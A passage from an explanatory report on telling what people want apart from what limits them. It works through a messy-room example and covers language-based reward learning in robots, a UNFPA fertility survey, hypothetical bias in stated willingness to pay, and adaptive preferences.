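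The housing trial could have led to the same error. If Bergman and colleagues had offered only information and money, they might have concluded that most families preferred to stay where they were. But many families had too little time to search, and earlier failures had convinced them that they couldn't move. So when removing a barrier hardly changes what people do, they may not want what it blocked, they may face another barrier, or they may not believe that the first one is gone.

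## Asking people what they want and what stopped them

If a family stays where it is after somebody removes a barrier to moving, asking them may be the quickest way to find out why. Similarly, the visitor could ask Bob about his messy room, and he might answer that he would like it clean but has no time.

### Why a statement can break the tie

In the availability version, one Bob always has time but dislikes a clean room (q = 1, w = −2). The other likes a clean room but has time on only 13.5% of weekends (q = 0.135, w = 2). If the visitor initially considers the two equally likely, looking at the room doesn't change that.

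Bob's wants can affect the room only if he has a free weekend, but they can affect what he says he would like even if he doesn't.

Write x for the state of the room, u for what Bob says and ℓ for his limits. The probability of seeing the room and hearing the statement is

$$P(x, u \mid w, \ell) = P(x \mid w, \ell)\; P(u \mid x, w, \ell)$$

The first factor, the probability of a messy room, is 0.881 whether or not Bob wants the room clean, but the second factor can differ. Suppose Bob would say "I'd like it clean but I have no time" with probability 0.8 if he wants the room clean and 0.3 if he doesn't. If he says it, the probability that he wants the room clean rises from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73.

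The update depends on the two probabilities differing. If both Bobs were equally likely to say it, perhaps because nobody likes to admit preferring a mess, the odds would stay even.

The rank test gives the same result. Suppose the probability that Bob says he wants a clean room rises along a logistic curve, from 0.3 at w = −2 to 0.8 at w = 2. For the Bob who is seldom free, the derivative matrix with columns for q and w is

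$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.881 & 0.014 \\ 0 & 0.089 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row comes from the room and the second from the statement. The room alone gave a matrix of rank one, and the statement raises the rank to two. The zero is there because, in this example, how often Bob has time doesn't affect what he says he wants.

Some statements don't add a new row. If Bob says "I clean about one weekend in eight", he is reporting a probability the visitor could already estimate from the room. "I'm just not a tidy person" may be no better, because Bob may have concluded this by looking at his own room. In that case he has made the visitor's mistake, and his statement depends on his limits as much as the room does.

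A statement can also give evidence about one part of the question and none about another. The cost version had three possible Bobs, with (w, c) equal to (1, 3), (−1, 1) and (4, 6). If they start out equally likely and Bob says he would like the room clean, the probability that he does want it clean rises from 0.67 to 0.84. But the Bob who mildly likes a clean room and the Bob who badly wants one are still equally likely, at 0.42 each.

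### What different answers can reveal

Bob's sentence combined a want with a reason. It helps to separate the kinds of answer he could give, because they bear on different unknowns:

| What Bob says | What it is evidence about | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd like it clean" | The sign of w | How much he would like it |
| "I can't, I work every weekend" | q, how often he has time | Whether he would clean if he were free |
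| "I could, but it takes me all day" | c, as he believes it to be | Whether it really takes all day |
| "I don't care to" | w − c, or perhaps w | Whether he dislikes the result or the work |
| "I never go into that room" | n, whether he notices the mess | What he would do if he saw it |
| "If cleaning cost me nothing, I'd do it seven weekends in ten" | w | Whether he imagines this correctly |

People use "I can't" and "I don't care to" loosely. If Fay says she can't afford to have her dishwasher repaired, she means it literally. A tenant with £50,000 who says the same probably means that the repair isn't worth the money to her. So when a tenant says "I can't", the visitor should ask what exactly is stopping the tenant.

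Asking people which options they considered is useful because this is hard to observe. If the shopper who bought the expensive peanuts said, "I didn't see the other pack," that would explain the purchase without assuming they like flashy packaging. Gita and Hugo ate at the noodle shop equally often, but asking why they sometimes went to the cafe would reveal how they differ. Gita would say she thought the noodle shop was probably closed.

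Asking Bob about cost serves the same purpose as changing his circumstances did in the last section. In the cost version, if he answers seven weekends in ten, w is about 0.85. We know from the room that c is 2 higher than w, so c is about 2.85. If he answers ten and is rounding to the nearest weekend, we learn only that w is above about 3.

A hypothetical question can also remove every limit at once, which is rarely possible in real life. "If cleaning cost you nothing" removes c but not q, so if Bob works every weekend, he may still answer "never". A better question is "If you came home and someone had cleaned it, would you be pleased?" Bob then needs no time, effort or knowledge of the mess, so his answer should depend only on w. But he has to imagine the situation, whereas a family in the housing trial actually received the help.

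### Which question to ask

A visitor who can ask only one question should choose the one whose answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty most. The usual measure is the *mutual information* between the answer and the unknown:

$$I = H(u) - \sum_{w} P(w)\, H(u \mid w)$$

H is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is sure to happen has an entropy of zero. The first term is how unsure the visitor is about what Bob will say. The second is how unsure the visitor would still be after learning what Bob wants, so it measures the uncertainty that comes from things other than his wants.

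Hearing whether Bob says he would like the room clean gives the visitor 0.19 bits of information about which Bob he is, using the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. Asking how often he cleans gives no information, because both Bobs would give the same answer. Asking whether he usually has time at weekends gives 0.53 bits if he answers correctly 90% of the time, whichever Bob he is.

So the best way to find out what Bob wants may be to ask about his working hours. Given the state of his room, learning either his hours or how much he likes tidiness reveals the other, and some people will find it easier to be accurate about their hours.

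*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a cooking robot, which asks a question only when the expected information is worth the interruption. In the paper's example, somebody says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and starts boiling water. The robot infers that they probably want pasta and fetches some.

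That request contains a want and probably a limit. "Italian" describes what the person likes, while "quick" may only mean they are short of time tonight. The robot can treat both as preferences and still cook the right meal tonight. But if it remembered "quick" as a preference too, it might make the wrong dinner on a free Sunday.

### Combining words with actions

Researchers were inferring rewards from language before today's language models existed. Sumers and colleagues published *Learning rewards from linguistic feedback* in 2021, and Lin and colleagues worked on the same problem in 2022. Recent systems use a general language model to interpret what a person says, then combine the result with what the person does.

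People's actions alone still don't fully show what they want. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) reports that one of the strongest available models for images and text correctly identified only about 63% of people's preferences between options from their behaviour, and 52% of their preferences about sequences.

In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) study a driver who corrects a semi-autonomous car near some traffic cones. A nudge of the steering wheel might mean the driver wants to avoid the cones, change lanes or get closer to a puddle. If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", the first explanation becomes much more likely.

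Their reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the nearest cone. One language model picks out the features that the driver's words refer to. A second suggests how far each weight should move, and how confident it is in the suggestion. The program then updates the weight θᵢ of each feature:

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\, \Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i \sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

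ΔΦᵢ is how much the nudge changed the feature, and μᵢ is the shift the driver's words suggest. σᵢ² is large when the second model is unsure of that shift. Λᵢ is large when the words don't refer to the feature, which keeps the feature's weight close to where it was.

Suppose a nudge increases the car's distance from the cones by 1 and reduces its centring in the lane by 1. A program that learned only from the nudge, with Λ = 1, would raise the weight on avoiding cones by 1 and lower the weight on lane position by the same amount. If the person also makes a clear statement about cones, with μ = 2, σ² = 0.25 and Λ = 1 for the cones, and μ = 0, σ² = 10 and Λ = 100 for the lane, the cone weight rises by 1.8 and the lane weight falls by only 0.01. With a vague "Stay away!", say with μ = 0.5 and σ² = 10 for the cones, the cone weight would rise by 0.95, nearly the same as with the nudge alone.

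In a simulated scene with a cone and a puddle, the weights QuickLAP learned had an error of 0.08, compared with 0.59 for a method that used only the nudge and 0.30 for one that used words only to choose which weights the nudge could change. QuickLAP's result varied a lot between phrasings of the instruction, with a standard error of 0.11.

A version that left the nudge out of the update did about as well as the full system in the simulations, although its language models still received a description of what the nudge had changed. This was easy because the simulated speakers named the right feature or at least hinted at it. In a study with 15 ordinary drivers, the drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any feature. The full system had a significantly lower error in that study than either words or nudges alone. Participants also preferred it, but they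 didn't find it significantly easier to use.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use language in a similar way for a robot arm that carries a mug past a person and a laptop. Somebody shows the robot a path and gives an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that instruction. During training, the program adds random noise to each of the other numbers and penalises the learned reward if the noise changes its value. This trains the reward to ignore those numbers, but one wrongly marked as irrelevant can still have some influence.

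If the instruction is just "Stay away", another language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one between the same two points. A path that bends around the table suggests the person meant "Stay away from the table". In tests on six simple preferences with vague instructions, the model's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time.

The main simulations drew on 242 possible preferences about five features, such as keeping the mug close to the table or away from the person's face. The researchers checked how often the learned reward picked the better of two paths. Masked IRL matched or beat a standard method that also received the instructions but had no information about which numbers mattered. The standard method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do equally well. On a real robot, the chosen paths fell short of the best available ones by 44.8%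 less with Masked IRL than with the standard method.

### Asking about what somebody overlooked

People teaching a robot can't attend to everything, so a demonstration may not show something they care about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry coffee. The teacher carefully keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it gets to a person. The mug also passes an apple at various distances, because nobody minds how close it gets.

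The demonstrations look much the same for the person and the apple. In the paper's simulations, a feature influences behaviour through the product βw, where w is how much the teacher cares about the feature and β is how much attention they pay to it. The product is zero if they don't care, or if they care but pay no attention. This is the same ignorance problem as with Bob's spare room.

The robot sorts the features into three groups before it asks anything. It uses a statistical test to find the features that the demonstrations controlled poorly, and a language model to judge which ones are irrelevant from a description of the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It discards what it learned about the overlooked features and starts again without assumptions about their weights.

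The robot then chooses the pair of possible movements with the highest mutual information, shows both to the teacher and asks which they prefer, repeating this with new pairs. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the overlooked features, so the pairs mostly differ in those. The robot can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the teacher to focus on it.

In simulations, this starting point did better than the standard method, which treats the demonstrations as equally reliable for every feature. The learned reward led to results 13.0% better after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the teacher had overlooked two features. In a study with 12 people, the new starting point and the explanations each improved results significantly after ten questions, and the two worked better together.

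Answering was also physically easier than giving new demonstrations. Participants rated its physical demand at 3.8, while a separate group who had guided the robot by hand rated theirs at 31.7. The difference in overall workload was too small to rule out chance.

However, if teachers think only about one feature, such as the distance to the person, their answers don't show how to weigh it against others, such as the safety of the laptop. In simulations with one overlooked feature, results with explanations improved at first and then got worse. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Similarly, after learning that Bob would like a clean room, the visitor still doesn't know whether Bob likes his free Sundays more.

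### Can these systems tell wants from limits?

The tests of QuickLAP and Masked IRL measure whether the systems can tell features that matter to somebody from features that happened to change at the same time, not whether they can tell wants from limits. Both systems infer only the weights in a reward. QuickLAP's model does include the effort of making a large correction, but it treats the size of that effort as a known number instead of learning it for each driver.

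Masked IRL could treat a physical limit as a preference when it compares a demonstration with the shortest path. Suppose two people guide the robot arm around the laptop, one to protect the laptop and the other because a stiff shoulder prevents them from reaching over it. If both say "Go around", the system will probably infer that both want the mug kept away from the laptop. A test could include people with such limits and let them say "I can't reach over it", but neither paper reports one.

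One incident in the driving study comes close. A participant said "stay away" while mistakenly steering towards the obstacle. The system gave some weight to the words, so it didn't simply learn that the driver liked obstacles. But it treated both the words and the steering as noisy signals of what the driver wanted, and didn't infer anything about how well the driver could steer. Abi Nader and colleagues also say they haven't measured how the system handles contradictions in general.

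Merker and colleagues come closest, because overlooking something you care about is a limit on attention, while ignoring something you don't care about reflects what you want. The robot's explanation can also separate the two, because it changes people's limits by raising β and hopefully leaves w unchanged. Somebody who cares about the distance will then choose consistently between movements that differ in it, and somebody who doesn't will choose at random. The exclusion restriction could fail if the explanation makes people think that the distance ought to matter.

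However, the robot chooses what to ask about using the language model's estimate of what people usually care about when they carry coffee. If someone did care about the apple, the robot would still start with a weight near zero on it and would seldom ask about it. The study with people didn't test this step, because the researchers gave the robot the correct groups. They also told the participants what the robot's objectives were, so nobody was reporting a want of their own.

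Research on limits has mostly proceeded separately. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) describes a method that forms hypotheses about which actions a robot can carry out. It scores each hypothesis by how well it predicts the behaviour of the robot and of a partner who adapts to the robot. A flatmate's behaviour can also be informative, since if Bob's flatmate always takes the top shelf, Bob may be unable to reach it. The method infers capabilities from actions, whereas the three language systems infer rewards from words and actions. To handle Bob's case, a system would have to treat one sentence as evidence about both his capabilities and his rewards.

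### How many children people want and have

Surveys have long asked people what they want and what limits them together. Birth rates are a good comparison because they are a state of the world that many people read as a preference. In *The fertility fallacy* (2025), UNFPA, the United Nations' population agency, observes that policymakers often assume people who have children both can and want to, and that people who don't have them either can't or don't want to.

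For UNFPA's *The real fertility crisis* (2025), the polling firm YouGov surveyed 14,256 adults online in 14 countries that together hold more than 37% of the world's population. The countries ranged from South Korea, where the birth rate is very low, to Nigeria, where it is high. In every country, the most common number of children people wanted was two.

People of reproductive age said whether they expected to have their ideal number, and people aged 50 or over said whether they had done so:

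| Compared with their ideal number | Expected, reproductive age | Actual, 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 37% | 38% |
| Fewer | 11% | 31% |
| More | 7% | 12% |
| Didn't know or didn't say | 45% | 19% |

In the younger group, 18% expected to miss their ideal. That is about a third of those who answered, but the people who didn't answer may be quite different. In the older group, 43% had missed theirs.

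*The “real fertility crisis”?* (Nater, 2025), a critical article for the advocacy group Population Connection, compares wishes with birth rates. South Korea has about 0.8 births per woman, and 40% of the women there said that they would ideally have two children. Nigeria has 4.3 births per woman, yet 34% of the women said two and only 21% said four or more. The survey suggests that much of the difference in birth rates comes from something other than wishes, and that inferring wishes from birth rates alone would exaggerate how much Koreans and Nigerians differ in the families they want. However, the Nigerian sample was small and covered only people who use the internet.

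The average number of children can also match what people want when some have more than they wanted and others have fewer. If four women each want two children, but two of them have one and the other two have three, the average is two even though none of them has the number she wanted. One person can face both problems. Almost 13% of respondents had experienced an unintended pregnancy, themselves or through their partner, and had been unable to have a child when they wanted one.

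Nater argues that if people mostly want two children, a world average of 2.2 births per woman still means more unintended births than families smaller than their members wanted. This doesn't follow, because the most common wish isn't the same as the average wish, and even a comparison of averages would give only the net difference between the children people had and the children they wanted. In the survey, more people over 50 had too few children by their own account than had too many. Nater also argues that being forced to bear a child is a more serious harm than having fewer children than one hoped for, and that argument doesn't depend on this comparison.

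The survey also asked about reasons. People whose ideal was at least one child could choose any number of factors that had led them, or were likely to lead them, to have fewer children than they had first wanted:

| Factor | South Korea | Sweden | Nigeria | All 14 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial limitations | 58% | 19% | 32% | 39% |
| Unemployment or insecure work | 26% | 5% | 16% | 21% |
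| Housing | 31% | 6% | 14% | 19% |
| No suitable partner | 10% | 17% | 9% | 14% |
| Infertility or difficulty conceiving | 12% | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| Change of heart | 14% | 4% | 17% | 13% |
| Partner wanted fewer | 13% | 9% | 19% | 13% |

Most of these are limits, but a change of heart is a change in wants. A partner's wishes limit the respondent, but they are also what the partner wants. The list therefore lets people report either kind of cause, which a count of births doesn't reveal. The answers also show that the same state can have different causes. Sweden also has one of the lower birth rates in the survey, but Swedes mentioned money only a third as often as Koreans.

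News reports sometimes overstated the result. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, carried a report that financial limitations had prevented 39% of people from having a child. But the question covered factors that had led or might lead to fewer children, and people could tick several, so the figure doesn't show that money had already stopped 39% of them or was their main reason.

The sample has other weaknesses. In Indonesia, Morocco, Nigeria and Thailand it represents only internet users, and in Morocco only married people could take part. According to the same news report, the survey was a pilot for research in 50 countries and included too few people to compare age groups within a country.

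The ideal number itself is the hardest thing to interpret. The survey also asked what might lead people to have more children than they ideally wanted, and the most common answer, at 21%, was better economic conditions. UNFPA says this answer is open to interpretation. People with more money may face more pressure from a partner or relatives, or they may become more open to another child.

Some people may also have already allowed for their limits when they gave their ideal. A couple in a small flat may say that two children would be ideal because they can't picture a home with room for three. Their answer would then be closer to w − c than to w, like Bob's "I don't care to", and the survey would understate how many children they would want if they had more space. Asking the same people how many they would want if housing and childcare cost nothing would help show how common this is.

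Even an accurate list of reasons wouldn't show what would happen if someone removed one of them. UNFPA reports that most government efforts to raise birth rates seem to have had little long-term effect. This might mean that money matters less than people say, that the payments were too small to change what a family could afford, or that recipients still lacked a suitable partner or a secure job. Similarly, the Seattle families who got only information and money still lacked help with their search.

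## Checking whether what people say can be relied on

The birth-rate survey relied on people to report accurately what they wanted and what stood in their way, just as the visitor relies on Bob. Bob said he would like a clean room but had no time. This raised the probability that he wanted one from 0.5 to 0.73, but only because the visitor assumed he would say so with probability 0.8 if he wanted one and 0.3 if he didn't.

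If embarrassment raises the second figure to 0.6, the probability reaches only 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 0.57, and his answer carries 0.03 bits of information about what he wants, down from 0.19. If both figures are 0.8, the probability stays at 0.5. Asking him again wouldn't help much, because whatever made him say it the first time will probably make him repeat it.

### What people say they would pay

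Economists have the most evidence about unreliable answers on prices, because they can compare what people say they would pay with what they pay when the money is real. The difference is called *hypothetical bias*. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3 on average.

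Murphy, Allen and colleagues used stricter inclusion criteria in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. They kept only studies that measured hypothetical and actual values in the same way and in money, which left 28 studies with 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35. A few extreme results, including one ratio of 25, pulled up the mean.

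The bias seems to be smaller for ordinary consumer goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, estimate that it averages 21% across 77 studies.

Suppose Bob says he would pay £27 to have his room cleaned. Depending on which study the visitor uses to adjust this figure, they would divide it by 1.21, 1.35 or 3, giving £22, £20 or £9. If a cleaner charges £15, Bob seems likely to hire one under the first two adjustments but not the third.

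People also tend to overstate more when they name larger amounts. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, people who say they would pay $10 barely overstate, while those who say $32.50 overstate by a factor of 2. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias for more expensive products. They had expected this because people who don't have to pay can ignore their budgets.

A budget limits what someone can pay, so a hypothetical answer may reflect what they want better than a payment does. If Bob says he would pay £27 for cleaning but pays £20, he may want it as much as he said and have only £20 to spare. His answer would then mislead a cleaning firm, but not a visitor who wants to know how much he would like a clean room. He may also have answered carelessly or wanted to seem tidy, and the ratio of the two amounts doesn't show which explanation is right.

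The meta-analyses disagree about which questions produce the least bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias with indirect methods, which mostly infer a price from such choices. They may disagree partly because Murphy and colleagues counted a yes-or-no question about a single price as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt counted it as a direct question.

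### Warning people about the bias

One simple remedy is to warn people, before they answer, that respondents usually exaggerate. Economists call this *cheap talk*. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, analysed 131 studies and found that the bias was reduced by this warning, by persuading people that their answers would have consequences, and by asking them afterwards how certain they were.

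The evidence for cheap talk is less consistent across individual studies. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined 172 articles that published their warnings. Only 10% of the warnings had all three parts of the original script: a description of the bias, an explanation of it and the reason it mattered. Of the twelve articles that also tested whether the warning worked, three found that it did and four had mixed results.

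Some of the warnings that seemed to fail may have had little bias to remove. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that the warnings work better when the actual bias is larger. Some of the apparent successes are also doubtful. The researchers showed only that warned people gave lower figures, and without comparing those figures with real payments, they couldn't tell whether the warning had made honest people's answers too low.

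Several recent experiments have found no significant average difference between real and hypothetical choices. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows why hypothetical choices can still mislead a researcher about the effect of a change. Suppose people say they would pay £3 for a plain packet of coffee, and do pay £3. If the packet has a sustainability label, they say they would pay £4 but actually pay £3.20. A test on the plain packet would find no bias, but the survey would exaggerate the label's effect fivefold, as £1 instead of 20p. The visitor faces the same risk when asking Bob how much more often he would clean if he had more time.

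The "real" choices in these comparisons are often not very realistic either. In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues reviewed studies that asked people to choose between described options. In 39 of them, the benchmark was another experiment in which choices had some real consequences, and only 7 used behaviour that researchers observed without influencing it. People also don't always overstate. According to one study they quote, surveys usually give a substantially *lower* value for saving travel time than real journeys do.

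### Fitting one model to words and actions

Instead of correcting the answers with an average from other studies, the visitor can compare Bob's answers with his own behaviour. Around 1990, the transport researchers Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed a way to estimate one model from stated and observed choices together. It assumes that the same tastes lie behind both but allows them to contain different amounts of random noise. In Bob's case,

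$$P_{\text{does}} = s(v), \qquad P_{\text{says}} = s(\mu v)$$

where v is the value of cleaning minus its cost in a given situation, s is the logistic function and μ is the relative scale. If μ is below 1, Bob's answers are noisier than his actions. It could also be above 1. People often choose less carefully when nothing is at stake, but Haghani and colleagues note that survey data typically contain less measurement error, probably because the researcher decides exactly what the options are.

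Suppose the visitor has watched Bob on ordinary weekends and on weekends when someone promised him a treat for cleaning. The visitor then asks how often he would clean in each case, and how often he would clean if it cost him nothing. The table gives each probability with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), in brackets:

| Situation | How often he cleans | How often he says he would |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weekend | 0.119 (−2) | 0.269 (−1) |
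| Weekend with a treat | 0.269 (−1) | 0.378 (−0.5) |
| Cleaning costs him nothing | never observed | 0.622 (0.5) |

In the first two rows, the log-odds of what he says are half those of what he does, so μ is 0.5. In the last row, μw is 0.5, so w is 1. His behaviour shows that w − c is −2, so c is 3. This is the Bob who mildly likes a clean room and finds cleaning tiring. Without the correction for noise, the visitor would have put w at 0.5.

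The first two rows also test whether the two sources agree. If Bob had said he would clean half the time for a treat, the first row would need a μ of 0.5 and the second a μ of 0, so no single scale would fit. With real data, the analyst fits the two sources together and then separately, and calculates

$$2\,(L_{\text{does}} + L_{\text{says}} - L_{\text{joint}})$$

where each L is the log-likelihood of the best fit. Here the separate models have five free numbers and the joint model has four. If the tastes really are the same, the result will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time in a large sample. A larger result suggests that Bob's words and actions don't reflect the same tastes.

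Passing this test would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the estimate of w depends on the third row, where there is no behaviour to compare with his answer. Bob might predict his ordinary weekends well and still be too optimistic about what he would do if cleaning were effortless. The method is most useful when the new situation is similar to ones people already face. For instance, *Stubbing out hypothetical bias* (Buckell and Hess, 2019) combined the two kinds of data to improve predictions about the tobacco market.

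### Wanting something only afterwards

People also adjust what they say they wanted to fit what happened. After years in a messy room, Bob may say that he has always liked it that way, which adds little to what the visitor could learn from looking at the room.

Demographers worry about how parents answer when asked whether they had wanted a child, since few like to say that a child they love was unwanted. *Didn't Plan One but got One* warns that asking afterwards tends to undercount unwanted and mistimed pregnancies. The same reluctance could have led some older people in the UNFPA survey to give the family they had as their ideal.

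To test for this, researchers ask women about their wishes for children before a pregnancy and again during or after it. *An Assessment of Childbearing Preferences in Northern Malawi* compares the two answers for 1,136 married women. Women whose birth or pregnancy matched their earlier wishes called it wanted 74% of the time, but those who had earlier said they wanted no more children called it unwanted only 14% of the time. The 29% of women who were still pregnant when asked again answered much like the rest, so affection for a child already born can't be the whole explanation.

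However, the 14% figure probably exaggerates how much people rationalise. Nobody asked the women what they wanted in the month they conceived, so some may have changed their minds before then. Those women were more likely to become pregnant than the ones who still wanted to stop.

Other evidence is hard to explain as simple rationalisation. *Longitudinal examination of changing fertility intentions and behaviors over a four-year period* reports that some women in urban Senegal came to describe an unintended pregnancy as intended, but others did the reverse. *Pregnancy intentions by sexual orientation among pregnancies across the life course* reports that the more time had passed since a pregnancy, the more often people called it unwanted, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They couldn't tell whether people's memories had changed or the earlier pregnancies really had been different.

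Asking people beforehand avoids the problem of hindsight, and their answers have some predictive value. *Fertility preferences and subsequent childbearing* (2020) notes that studies that follow people over time invariably find that a wish to stop or continue having children strongly predicts later births. But wishes change, so an answer from two years ago may be out of date. The visitor should ask Bob now how he would like his room to look next month, and ask him again then.

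### When people stop wanting what they can't have

Bob might also tell the truth about what he wants now, but want it only because of his limits. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster explained such adaptive preferences with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The household that had learned to like whatever food it could get is another example. People form these preferences without deciding to and usually without noticing.

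Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from those people form by deliberately training themselves to want only what is available, as the Stoics recommended, and from those they learn through experience. Someone who comes to prefer the city after living in both the city and the country should still prefer it after moving back to the country, whereas an adaptive preference tends to change back when the options do.

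Elster was criticizing the utilitarian idea that a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, fencing off the vineyard does the fox no harm if he no longer wants the grapes, which seems wrong if he stopped wanting them only because they were out of reach. Elster also noted that some people want things *more* because they can't have them, so an observer can't assume that limits make people understate their wants.

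The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about people living in long-term deprivation. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so it is hard to believe they were so much healthier. Sen concluded that people's reports of satisfaction are a poor measure of how well their lives are going.

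In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed Sen's approach, described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They seemed not to feel angry about this, because they had known nothing else. After a government programme taught them about their situation and their rights, they began to demand clean water and better services. In this report's terms, they had lacked knowledge as well as water, so treating their earlier silence as contentment would have been a mistake.

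Better measurement doesn't solve this problem. In one version of the Bob example, w is 2 when he moves in. After five years of weekend shifts, w has fallen to 0, and he says truthfully that he doesn't mind the mess. The shifts then end, and after a year of tidy rooms w is 2 again. A visitor who asks in the fifth year and measures everything perfectly will find that w is 0.

Here the limits have changed w itself, whereas until now the difficulty has been to separate the two. The exclusion restriction also fails, because free weekends change what Bob wants as well as giving him more time. Even if the visitor knew all three values, someone would still have to decide whether to help the Bob who doesn't mind the mess or the Bob who would prefer a clean room after a year of having one.

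A serious objection to discounting adapted wants is that it lets outsiders overrule people about their own lives. Uma Narayan (2002) discusses women in a Sufi community in Delhi who live in seclusion and veil themselves. They know what they lose and gain by this, and she argues that it is wrong to treat them as dupes. Elizabeth Barnes (2009) raises a related worry that when disabled people say they are content, their statements are easily dismissed as adaptation. An observer who takes complaints as evidence that people want change, and contentment as evidence that they have adapted, can't be proved wrong.

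Nussbaum's reply is that governments should give people real options and leave them free to refuse. Someone who fasts with food in the house is in a different position from someone who is starving. This works well for Bob, since others can give him a free weekend without cleaning his room against his will. It works less well when money is short, because paying for options people say they don't want leaves less for what they ask for.

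A reasonable compromise is to require specific evidence before discounting what somebody says. The evidence might be that the person never had the option or never knew about it, and that similar people who got it came to value it. Even then, the evidence is a better reason to offer the person a trial and ask again than to decide for them.

### Does speech escape the impossibility theorem?

Speaking is behaviour, so asking people what they want does not get around the theorem that any behaviour fits any reward. A complete description of Alice's policy includes her reply to every question, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to those replies just as it does to her steps.

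Suppose Alice goes round the carpet and says that she likes it clean. She may be honest, or she may want it marked and always speak and act against what she wants. The visitor could ask whether she is sincere, but her reply would be more behaviour that both explanations could account for.

To trust her, the visitor has to assume, as with Bob, that people are more likely to say they want something when they do want it. This is a normative assumption, and comparing words with actions can't fully justify it. For example, Murphy and colleagues could measure how much people overstate value only by assuming that real payments show the true value, but a payment also depends on the buyer's budget.

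Many people find it acceptable to rely on what others say, partly because language would hardly work otherwise. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1975 that a community uses a language only if its members have a convention of being truthful in it and trusting one another. If nobody's use of "I want" had anything to do with what they wanted, children could not learn what the words mean. This supports trusting people in general, but it doesn't guarantee that Bob is telling the truth about his room.

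There is also a moral reason to rely on what people say. Doing so gives them some authority over how others treat them and lets them object when a helper has misunderstood. A visitor who inferred what Bob wanted only from his room would give him no chance to correct any mistake.

Trusting people doesn't mean accepting everything they say about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have blind spots about their own biases. When Bob's statements conflict, the visitor needs another normative assumption, such as a rule to believe what Bob says he would enjoy over what he predicts he would do.

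The assumption is harder to defend when a robot asks a language model what Bob wants instead of asking Bob. The model learned largely from what people have written, including hypothetical promises, excuses and accounts given after the event, so it may reproduce the same distortions, and Bob isn't there to correct them. One could check this by asking the model what people would pay in experiments that measured both stated and real payments. If its estimates were closer to the stated payments, it would be predicting what people say more than what they do.

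## Reporting a range of answers and acting on it

A visitor who has looked at Bob's room, read his rota and asked him what he wants may still have several explanations that fit. *Partial identification* means reporting every value that fits the data and the assumptions, instead of choosing one value by an assumption nobody can check, such as that the simplest explanation is true.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers often give exact answers that their evidence can't support, partly because other scientists reward strong findings and the public wants simple advice. He also criticises the habit of choosing the simplest theory that fits, since he knows of no serious reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true or that choosing them leads to better decisions. "Bob likes the mess" may be the wrong explanation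 of his room even though it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

### Adding one assumption at a time

Molinari describes a procedure that starts from the data alone, adds assumptions in steps and reports how each step changes the range. Bob's room is clean on 11.9% of Mondays. If the choice formula holds with β = 1, the visitor can say this about w, how much Bob likes a clean room:

| What the visitor assumes | What w can be |
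|---|---|
| Cleaning is not a pleasure in itself | −2 or more |
| Also, Bob always has time and notices the mess | −2 or more |
| Also, cleaning costs him between 3 and 4 | 1 to 2 |
| Also, cleaning costs him exactly 3 | 1 |

The last row looks the most informative, but the visitor has seen the same room in every row. Only the assumptions have changed.

Assuming that Bob always has time doesn't raise the lower end of the range, because if he were short of time, w would be higher than it seems. So if the effort of cleaning is at least 3, w is at least 1, however little free time he has. A visitor who only wants to know whether Bob likes a clean room therefore doesn't need to guess his working hours.

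Two visitors who disagree about how tiring cleaning is can both accept the answer "−2 or more", though it is imprecise. They can also see that measuring the effort would narrow the range.

### Where the tenants keep their bicycles

The same approach works when the observer doesn't know what options people had. Suppose the tenants of a large building keep their bicycles in the hall (50%), on a balcony (30%) or in the cellar (20%). A visitor can count the bicycles but doesn't know who has a balcony or a cellar key. Each tenant ranks the three places without ties and uses the best one available.

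If some tenants may have had only one place they could use, and nobody knows how many, the count can't be used to tell what tenants like, because all of them might hate the place they use.

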